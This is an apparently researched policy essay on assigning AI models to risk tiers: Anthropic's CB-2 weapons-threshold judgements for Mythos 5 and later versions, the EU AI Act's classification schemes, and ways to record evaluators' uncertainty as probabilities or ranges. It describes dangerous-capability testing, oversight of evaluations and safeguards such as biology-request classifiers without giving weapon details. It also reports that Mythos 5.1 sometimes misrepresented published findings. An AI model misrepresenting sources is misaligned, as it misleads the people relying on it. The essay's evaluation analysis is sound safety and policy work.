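A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. It would have to enable a well-resourced team to complete the whole process, from design to use, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. In February, Anthropic found CBRN-4, the predecessor of this threshold, harder to rule out for Opus 4.6 than it would have liked. In June, it determined that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models"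 and thought the model was near the border.

The best evidence for the higher tier came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease. Independent graders ranked two of the three generalist teams above all three specialist teams, and estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

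With only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five even if they and the specialists had been equally good. The exercise therefore does not show that generalists do better with Mythos 5, but the result would be surprising if specialists still had a large advantage.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 in the lower tier. When experts tried to get dangerous help from it, the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an approach they considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic added that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best out of Mythos 5 took expertise in both science and language models. The company could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's designs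 would work.

Anthropic believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers and might already replace world-class experts "in a few areas". It judged that this fell short of the CB-2 definition, which covers the process from end to end. An evaluator who thought it was enough to replace the expert at the most difficult stage would put the model in CB-2 based on the same facts.

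An evaluator who read the definition as Anthropic did but was more cautious would do the same. Anthropic was also not fully confident that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, the lower weapons threshold, but it assigned that tier by default and would have needed compelling evidence to do otherwise. When it was unsure about CB-2, it left the model in the lower tier. In the same document, Anthropic thus required evidence of safety to keep the model out of CB-1 but evidence of danger to move it into CB-2. There may be a good case for this, since the two thresholds concern different attackers and the safeguards for CB-1 already existed, but Anthropic did not make that case in the document.

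Anthropic widened its safeguards anyway, so the label mattered less than it might have. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research and pass blocked requests to a weaker model. It planned to give vetted users access to the full biological abilities through a separate programme. In effect, the company created a level between CB-1 and CB-2 that has no name in its policy. It still thought that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected abilities through a determined attempt, such as stealing the model, but it did not believe that such states were prioritising this. Overall, it estimated that the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons was low but higher than for any earlier model.

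### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

In September, Anthropic determined that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2. This time it held the judgement "with some uncertainty".

| | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crop-disease exercise | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Two specialist teams narrowly outscored three generalist teams overall |
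| Chemistry experts' ratings | At or near the level of a specialist | Two experts: comparable to a knowledgeable specialist; one expert: no useful help |
| Biology experts' ratings | Two experts: comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better | Median of 2 out of 4: saves an expert meaningful time |
| Anthropic's stated confidence | "much less clear and obvious" than before | "some uncertainty" |
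| Determination | Below CB-2 | Below CB-2 |
| Biological safeguards | Wider than for weaker models | Same as for Mythos 5 |

The September wording sounds firmer, but it is hard to tell whether Anthropic had become more confident. Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5, which should have made CB-2 harder to rule out. But specialists had regained a narrow lead in the crop exercise, and biologists who had tested both models rated the new one no higher than the old. Anthropic also found two more weaknesses it considered disqualifying. The model occasionally misrepresented published findings in ways only someone who knew the field would catch, and it wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

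These findings came largely from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were worse in this version than in the released model. It said this modestly reduced its confidence. None of its phrases has a fixed meaning, and "some uncertainty" could describe a 10% or a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold.

The three chemistry experts disagreed widely about the model, but their ratings were all consistent with the same tier. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two gave ratings equivalent to a 3, and the third gave a 0. None gave a 4, the rating closest to the CB-2 definition, but with so few experts, replacing one of them could have changed that result.

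Outside reviewers who had only the public evidence also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, but they worried that the judgement depended on too few people. They estimated that Anthropic might have used fewer than ten experts in the most important exercises. They also doubted that slow tests with subjective grading could keep pace with new models, and asked for automated tests of the hardest steps in making a weapon.

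The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had under-tested the model on one of its automated tasks, which involved analysing and designing biological sequences. Human participants had been told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of computing and a million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

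Anthropic published a result that lends this some support. Mythos 5.1 scored higher on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, although the reports may explain much of the gain. A higher score would probably not have changed the tier, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the best human participants on this task. Anthropic had kept it below CB-2 because of its weak ideas and judgement in open-ended work.

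The reviewers' remaining complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk. Frontier Design Group had worked on the crop exercise, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had provided the sequence tasks, and METR had tested the model's ability to automate research. But the reviewers found no sign that an outsider had checked Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2. At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision and get answers to follow-up questions. They gave as an example a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report by SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI.

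SecureBio's published rules for its assessments require it to request versions of a model without safety filters, disclose any funding, and tell readers if its access was insufficient. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. These terms are stricter than the ones METR worked under in the spring. However, SecureBio is not fully independent of Anthropic's evidence, because it helped build several of the tests that the company uses for CB-1.

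In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of Anthropic's August report. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in that report without changing its conclusions.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The evidence on the two earlier models gives some grounds for this doubt. Anthropic kept them below the threshold because of weaknesses that experts found by working with a nearly finished model, and it has no score showing how close those weaknesses are to disappearing. If a new training method removed them all at once, a handful of testers would probably be the first to notice,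 shortly before the planned release.

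## How do laws and regulators sort AI systems into tiers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own thresholds and then judged whether their models had crossed them. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets the thresholds in law but leaves much of the judging to the companies. It has two schemes. One sorts AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing. The other covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and singles out the most capable of them.

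### Sorting by use

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the EU law, lists four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The remaining systems have no specific duties under this scheme.

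A system's level can depend as much on where it is used as on what it does. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count software that infers emotions from the way someone types as emotion recognition, which is normally high-risk, but exclude software that analyses only the words typed. An employer who used such emotion recognition software on staff would be breaking the law unless the purpose was medical or safety-related. The levels also overlap, because a high-risk emotion recognition system has transparency duties too.

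The newest ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). Under this ban, a system's category can depend on its safeguards. An ordinary image generator becomes illegal to sell if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and its provider, the company that puts it on the market, lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether a product is banned because they got different results or judged the adequacy of the measures differently.

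### The high-risk test

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. First, it can be a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Second, it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

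In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component that only assists users or improves performance does not count. Some systems may therefore have left the high-risk category even though the systems themselves did not change.

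Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. The provider can claim the exemption if the system does any one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as a drafted text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
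- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job.

The exemption depends mostly on the kind of task a system performs rather than on how much risk it poses. According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of the conditions can count as not posing a significant risk even though some risk may remain, without a separate assessment of that risk. But the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the rule about materially influencing decisions. Lawyers could disagree about whether meeting a condition is sufficient or whether the system must also not materially influence decisions.

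### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a human recruiter decides whom to interview. Most lawyers would probably call this software high-risk. Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and the Commission's draft guidelines give a ranking tool as an example even though recruiters can override it. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, also reads the draft to mean that software that heavily influences which candidates advance is high-risk, even if a recruiter is formally responsible for the decision.

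The Commission considers another recruitment tool exempt, one that organises CV information into a searchable database. A product between the two is harder to classify, such as software that extracts languages and years of experience from each CV. If a recruiter searches for German speakers with five years of bookkeeping, the software lists every applicant, starting with those who meet both criteria.

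A lawyer for the provider could argue that this is still a searchable database. The recruiter chooses the criteria, the software matches them to stated facts, and no one is removed from the list. The software doesn't predict anything about anyone, and the Commission accepts that simply classifying people by characteristics such as age or height is not necessarily profiling.

A lawyer for a rejected applicant could reply that, under the draft guidelines, systems that score or rank data do not qualify for the procedural exemption. The guidelines' examples of high-risk systems also include a tool that produces a shortlist from a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience. If 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the first 20 CVs, the order of the list determines whose application gets read. The lawyer could argue that the software is profiling applicants because it uses personal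 data to evaluate their fitness for a job.

The two lawyers agree about what the software does but disagree about what "evaluate" and "materially influence" mean, so most of their dispute comes from linguistic uncertainty. Data on how far down the list recruiters read would show how much the order matters, but would not settle whether counting matched criteria is an evaluation.

The draft is also unclear about why the CV database is exempt. It calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The difference could matter, because procedural tasks can take place during an assessment, while preparatory tasks must come before it. A recruiter who searches the database to choose between applicants has arguably started assessing them.

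### How often classification is unclear

In 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, tried to sort 106 business AI systems into the Act's risk tiers. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not clearly place the other 40%. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

Those figures are a poor guide to the current law because legislators later changed the text and the Commission has since published worked examples. They also measure how often one team was unsure, not how often separate teams would disagree. To measure disagreement, researchers would have to give several lawyers the same descriptions, compare their answers, and account for agreement by chance. Two lawyers who each labelled a random 20% of systems high-risk would still agree on about 68% of all systems, mostly ones that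 neither had labelled high-risk.

### Who settles a disputed use

The provider is the first to decide whether its system qualifies for the exemption. To claim it, the provider must document its reasons before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wants the document to describe the system's purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, identify the condition that exempts it, and show that it does not profile people. The provider does not have to state how confident it is that the exemption applies.

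The duty to document and register also applies only to systems that fall under Annex III. A provider that decides its product is outside the annex altogether doesn't have to register it as exempt, even if another lawyer would disagree, so the database will leave out some contestable decisions.

National market surveillance authorities can ask for the document, evaluate the system themselves and order the provider to comply. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, usually has this job instead. The Commission acknowledges in the general chapter of the draft guidelines that they will not be binding even when they are final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. At each of these stages, the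 system must be classified as either high-risk or not high-risk.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards companies need were late and national authorities were slow to set up supervision. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one harmonised standard for the Act.

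| Rules | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | Social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Ninth ban | "Nudification" apps | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Transparency | Marking AI-generated content | In force since August 2026, and since 2 December for certain older systems |
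| High-risk uses in Annex III | Ranking job applicants | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Robot-assisted surgery | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives the Commission time to finish its guidelines, which the Act required by February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

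### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A test based on intended use suits a hiring tool better than a model that can write, translate and program. For general-purpose systems, the Commission looks at how the provider presents them. If the provider markets a system for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, and a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to prevent this. The test still leaves out deliberate misuse, the main concern behind the developers' weapons and cybersecurity thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues argue that risk management for the most advanced AI must look beyond intended uses.

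The *EU AI Act* also classifies models themselves. Under Article 51, a model is classified as having *systemic risk* if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) in total. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

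For many models, developers can estimate training computation as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would use about 1.02 × 10^25 and exceed it. Evaluators would rarely disagree about which side of the line a model is on, but they might well doubt that the additional 13% of data had made it dangerous.

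The Act therefore lets the developer contest the presumption. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can include evidence that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model stays in the category.

A model below the threshold may still have high impact capabilities, so the Commission can also put it in the category on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must use criteria in the Act, including the number of users and the results of capability tests. A developer that disagrees with the designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

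The default thus depends on computation. Uncertainty about a model's risk counts against the developer if the model is above the threshold, but anyone who suspects that a model below it is dangerous may have to persuade the Commission to act. Anthropic also used different defaults for its two weapons thresholds when it assessed Mythos 5, but the Act sets its defaults in advance.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the developers' objections or its replies.

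### Tiers in the Code of Practice

The developer still has to work out which dangers a listed model poses and how severe they are. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signatories must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

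A company that signs the Code defines its own risk tiers for each danger. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a particular danger, the company can use other criteria. Two companies could therefore place equally dangerous models in different tiers and both comply with the Code.

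A signatory must also include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take into account that tests may have understated the model's abilities, that the model may improve later and that safeguards may fail. For example, a company that expected better tools to add ten points to a model's test score could treat the model as having crossed a threshold when it was still ten points short. The Code gives no formula for the margin's size.

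Signatories must normally have qualified outside evaluators test the model as well. They can skip this if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code has no rule for combining the results if the outside evaluators would put a model in a higher tier than the company's own staff would. The company decides, and the AI Office can challenge its decision.

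Companies may have a more formal way to handle internal disagreement. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people who provide assurance will find it easier to object to a convenient tier if they don't report to those who own the risk.

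Following the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

The Code allows a signatory to record doubt by expressing its estimate of a risk as a probability distribution. The signatory must also tell the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. But it may report the estimate as a single word such as "moderate", and the AI Office would then learn almost nothing from the estimate about how much the signatory's evaluators disagreed.

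## How can doubt across ordered tiers be written down?

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can also choose how to express doubt about risk. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, offers more options. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight forms, from a conclusion with no uncertainty attached to a two-dimensional probability distribution.

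An evaluator can usually express a judgment about ordered tiers in one of five forms: a label, a label with a confidence word, a range of tiers, a probability for each tier, or a set of probability distributions over the tiers. Each form records more of the evaluator's belief than the one before it, and most take more work. The evaluator may also need a way to say that there is too little evidence to judge.

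In a hypothetical example, five evaluators, A to E, assess the same AI system on a scale from tier 1, the least dangerous, to tier 4. Each gives a *tier distribution*, a set of probabilities, one for each tier, that add up to 1.

| Evaluator | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Label | Tier 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Tier 2 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Tier 2 | 0.40 |
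| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Tier 2 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Tier 3 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Tier 3 | 0.65 |

### Labels and confidence words

A label takes the least work, because each evaluator only has to name the most likely tier. This panel's majority label is tier 2. A reader who sees only that label can't tell that the vote was three to two, or that B was much closer to choosing tier 3 than C was. Researchers who pay people to label data for AI have the same problem. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier arguments that disagreement between labellers is useful information about how difficult a case is. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), some researchers now train models on the whole spread of labels instead of the majority's choice.

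A label can mislead even when it correctly names the most likely category. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, imagine a patient with chest discomfort. An AI tool gives a 52% probability of acid reflux, 18% of muscle pain and 30% of three serious conditions combined. If the tool reports only "reflux", the patient appears to have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. Weighting the risk of each condition by its probability gives 5.57%, more than fifty times as much. The label omits the probability of the other conditions, so the reader applies the risk of people who have reflux to someone who may not have it.

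Their other example uses the ordered categories in which radiologists grade breast scans, where "probably benign" means a cancer risk of at most 2%. Suppose a tool gives a 70% probability that a radiologist would choose this category and 30% for the next one up. If the cancer rates in the two categories are 1% and 6%, the patient's risk is 2.5%, which is above the limit for "probably benign". Evaluators usually can't do this calculation for AI tiers, which rarely come with such rates. But a developer that sees "tier 2" and prepares for a typical tier 2 system underestimates the risk in the same way, because even B, who chose that label, thinks there is a 40% chance that the system belongs higher.

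Humpherys and Jones show that a label leads to the same decision as the full distribution if the discarded probability is too small to push the risk across the level that triggers action. If the tool were 90% sure of "probably benign", the other 10% could add only half a percentage point to a risk of 1%, and the total would stay below 2%. This condition is harder to meet when the highest tier is thousands of times worse than the others, because even a small discarded probability can then change the decision.

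Adding a confidence word takes little extra effort, but evaluators need to agree on what words like Anthropic's "some uncertainty" mean. Replacing the word with a number still doesn't show how the remaining probability is split among the other tiers. A and C are both 60% confident in tier 2, but A gives tier 3 or higher a probability of 0.30 and C gives it 0.20. The gap is much larger in an example from Humpherys and Jones, where two cases have the same label and the same 70% confidence but risks of 1.3% and 27.7%.

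### A range of tiers

An evaluator who can't choose between two tiers can name both. This often fits how people disagree. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of AI models' responses on a five-point scale, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring points.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used ranges with a panel much like the invented one. Five emergency physicians independently rated each of 667 medical cases on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. They could choose two adjacent levels if both were defensible. Even so, they disagreed too much on 217 cases, about a third, for the researchers to assign an agreed answer, so the researchers kept the physicians' judgements on those cases as distributions.

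In AcuityBench, a range meant that both levels were defensible. A range could also mean that only one level is right and the evaluator doesn't know which. More tests could help in the second case but might not in the first, so the instructions should specify which meaning evaluators are to use.

They should also say how much probability a range must contain. All five members of the invented panel put at least 75% of their probability on tiers 2 and 3, so under a 75% requirement they could all report "tier 2 or 3". That would hide their disagreement, although C thinks tier 2 is four times as likely as tier 3 and D thinks tier 3 is three times as likely as tier 2. If the panel required 95% instead, every evaluator would need to name three of the four tiers, and a reader would learn very little.

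The probability outside the range matters too. D's range leaves out the 20% in tier 4. Humpherys and Jones show the danger of omitting such probability through the example of an insurer that receives only the two harmless diagnoses for the chest patient and scales their probabilities up to 100%. The insurer calculates a risk of 0.1% and refuses to pay for a scan. If it also knew that 30% of the probability belonged to unlisted conditions with risks between 10% and 50%, it could work out that the patient's total risk was between 3.1% and 15.1%. Likewise, D's readers could tell from "tier 2 or 3, with 80% probability" that the chance of tier 4 could be as high as 20%.

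### A probability for each tier

A tier distribution makes evaluators consider every tier, including the ones they think unlikely. It also records each evaluator's own doubt, which a count of votes leaves out. The panel's votes are 60% for tier 2, 40% for tier 3 and none for tier 4, even though every evaluator thinks there is at least a 5% chance of tier 4. Similarly, the distributions in AcuityBench show how the physicians' choices differed but not how unsure each physician was.

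For many decisions, the most useful figure is the *exceedance probability*, the probability that a system is in a given tier or any higher one. If *T* is the system's tier and *p*ₖ is the probability of tier *k*, then on a four-tier scale

P(*T* ≥ *k*) = *p*ₖ + … + *p*₄.

For B, the exceedance probabilities are 0.95 for tier 2, 0.40 for tier 3 and 0.05 for tier 4. Subtracting each one from the one before it recovers the original distribution.

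Exceedance probabilities suit tiers whose safeguards accumulate. Suppose tier 3 requires strong protection against theft, and tier 4 requires the same protection plus a pause in development. A developer deciding whether to install the protection needs to know the chance that the system is in tier 3 or 4. An evaluator who assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 to tiers 1 to 4 would label the system tier 2, the most likely tier, but give a 55% chance that it needs the protection.

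Exceedance probabilities also match how developers write thresholds. For each threshold, an evaluator can estimate the probability that the system has reached it. These probabilities can't rise from one tier to the next, so an evaluator who gives 0.30 for tier 3 or higher and 0.35 for tier 4 has made a mistake. Exceedance probabilities fit the EU's levels for AI uses less well, because a banned system doesn't need the human oversight that the law requires of a high-risk one.

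### Why average tiers mislead

An average is a poor substitute for the distribution. The panel's five labels average 2.4, which is not a tier, and rounding that to 2 hides the panel's disagreement again.

Averaging within a single evaluator's distribution is no better. B's average tier is

(0.05 × 1) + (0.55 × 2) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.05 × 4) = 2.40.

An evaluator with the distribution (0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.30) would also have an average of 2.40 but would think tier 4 six times as likely as B does. The average always equals 1 plus the sum of the exceedance probabilities for tiers 2, 3 and 4. A lower chance of reaching tier 2 can therefore cancel out a higher chance of reaching tier 4, even though the steps between tiers are not equally large.

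### Doubt about the system and doubt about the threshold

A probability distribution over tiers can mix doubt about the test results with doubt about the threshold. An evaluator might give tier 3 or higher a probability of 0.65 for either reason alone.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, show how much the threshold can matter. They reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names suggested that they were white or Black men. By a common rule of thumb, a selection process is discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. The model's rankings failed this test 55.4% of the time, but only 20.7% of the time under a standard based on statistical significance, which put the cut-off at about 67%.

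Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting the chance of harm as between 19.67% and 56.70%. This range spans 37 percentage points, but if either cut-off were fixed, the statistical uncertainty would span less than 3. Nearly all of the doubt is therefore about which cut-off to use. They class this doubt as epistemic uncertainty, though ranking more applicants would barely reduce it.

An organiser can separate the two kinds of doubt by asking about them separately:

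1. Write down each plausible reading of the threshold in concrete terms.
2. For each reading, ask how likely the system is to meet the threshold if that reading is correct.
3. Ask how likely each reading is to be the intended one.

Suppose the threshold for tier 3 covers models that can "replace a specialist". On a broad reading, a model meets it by replacing the specialist at the hardest stage of a project. On a strict reading, it has to do so from start to finish. E thinks there is a 70% chance that the broad reading is intended, and that the system has an 80% chance of meeting the threshold on the broad reading and a 30% chance on the strict one. Combining these gives

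(0.70 × 0.80) + (0.30 × 0.30) = 0.65,

which is E's figure in the table. If A is certain that the strict reading is intended, A's figure of 0.30 is the same as E's for that reading. The two evaluators then agree completely about the system, and whoever wrote the threshold could end their disagreement by clarifying it. If E had instead given 0.65 on both readings, clarifying the wording would not change E's estimate at all, and only more evidence about the system could.

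This is one reason EFSA wants assessors to define a question precisely before they put numbers on the answer (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*).

### When the probabilities are in doubt

Two evaluators might both give tier 3 or higher a probability of 0.40, one after months of testing and the other after reading a summary. The second evaluator's figure could easily change, but the two figures look the same. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that a single distribution can't express this kind of doubt about its own probabilities.

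One solution is to give a range for each probability. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an evaluator says that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing false information, instead of saying 40%. The evaluator considers this at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, but no more likely than getting heads in one. Wilson and colleagues also recommend stating whether the knowledge behind the range is strong, moderate or weak.

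Ranges for all the tiers define a *credal set*, which contains every tier distribution that fits within them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes such sets as a way to represent ambiguity, partial ignorance or conflicting evidence. Suppose E isn't confident in exact probabilities and gives these ranges instead:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
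| Highest | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) defines the *upper probability* of an event as the highest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *lower probability* as the lowest. For tier 3 or higher, the individual tiers' highest values add up to 0.85, but tier 2 has a probability of at least 0.20, so the upper probability is 0.80. Their lowest values add up to 0.40, but tiers 1 and 2 can have a probability of at most 0.55 together, so the lower probability is 0.45. Under E, the system therefore has a 45% to 80% chance of being in tier 3 or higher.

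A credal set can also represent the whole panel, whose probabilities for tier 3 or higher run from 0.20 to 0.80. E's range describes one person's doubt, but this one describes disagreement between five people, who could each be confident in their own figures. A reader needs to know which of these a range describes.

Credal sets demand the most from evaluators, who have to justify two figures for each tier and may make their ranges very wide to avoid being wrong. A set also does not show which of its distributions the evaluator finds most believable. Evaluators can help by adding a best estimate, as Red List assessors do when they use fuzzy numbers. If a rule requires action above 50%, E's range does not settle whether to act. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) still recommends the more complete treatments of uncertainty for high-stakes decisions about AI, so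 that decision-makers can see all of it. The extra work seems worthwhile when the range might cross a threshold for action, but hard to justify otherwise.

### Not enough evidence

An evaluator who has seen almost no evidence might want to give each tier a probability of 0.25, but this isn't neutral. It implies a 50% chance of tier 3 or higher and a 25% chance of tier 4, which is higher than the tier 4 estimate from D, the most worried member of the panel. The figures also depend on the number of tiers. If the developer added a fifth tier above the other four, an even spread would raise the chance of tier 3 or higher from 50% to 60%, even though no one had learned anything about the system.

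"Not enough evidence" should therefore be a separate answer. In a credal set, it corresponds to a range of 0 to 1 for every tier. EFSA likewise treats an "inconclusive assessment" as a separate form of expression. An even spread can be a real judgement if an evaluator has studied the system carefully and found that the evidence supports every tier equally. That evaluator should be willing to defend the 25% for tier 4.

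Evaluators who choose "not enough evidence" should say what is missing and what would allow them to judge. Otherwise the answer could hide a strong suspicion or let them avoid an unpopular conclusion. The developer also has to decide in advance how to treat the system until then. If a system with too little evidence stays unrestricted, the developer has a reason not to look for more. Anthropic's default for CB-1 avoided this problem.

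### Do numbers give false precision?

One objection to these probabilities is that they look more exact than they are. B probably couldn't explain why the chance of tier 3 is 0.35 rather than 0.30, and readers might mistake the figure for a measurement.

Some evidence supports this objection. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Their confidence in assessing their own uncertainty varied greatly. Their estimates of AI's effect also varied more when the AI could do harder tasks, so the numbers may be least reliable for the most capable models. AI evaluators might not help, because those that simulated experts in this study showed less uncertainty than the humans. Linzmayer and colleagues similarly found that 12 AI models' answers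 to ambiguous medical cases were generally more concentrated than physicians' answers.

But labels are usually worse. A company that treats "tier 2" as a fact is acting as if the probability of tier 2 were 100%, which nobody on the panel believes. Words such as "moderate" avoid this problem but leave readers to guess the number. EFSA heard similar objections during a year-long trial of its draft guidance by all its panels and units, but still decided that assessors should quantify the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as possible. The reasons Benford and colleagues give are that words are ambiguous, that they tend to imply value judgements that are not the assessors' to make, and that many decisions involve comparing quantities.

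It also helps to check whether a conclusion depends on the exact figures. The panel's main finding, that its members strongly disagree, would hold even if every evaluator's split of the probability between tiers 2 and 3 were off by 0.05 in either direction. All five labels would stay the same, and C and D would still be at least 50 percentage points apart on tier 3 or higher.

Rounding can distort the probabilities for tier 4 more seriously. If evaluators round to the nearest 5%, a 2% chance of the worst tier becomes zero, even though it could matter a great deal. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for new or rare dangers with little data. For tier 4, evaluators could choose between bands such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%. They would then claim less precision than with a single figure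 but could still distinguish a small chance from a negligible one.

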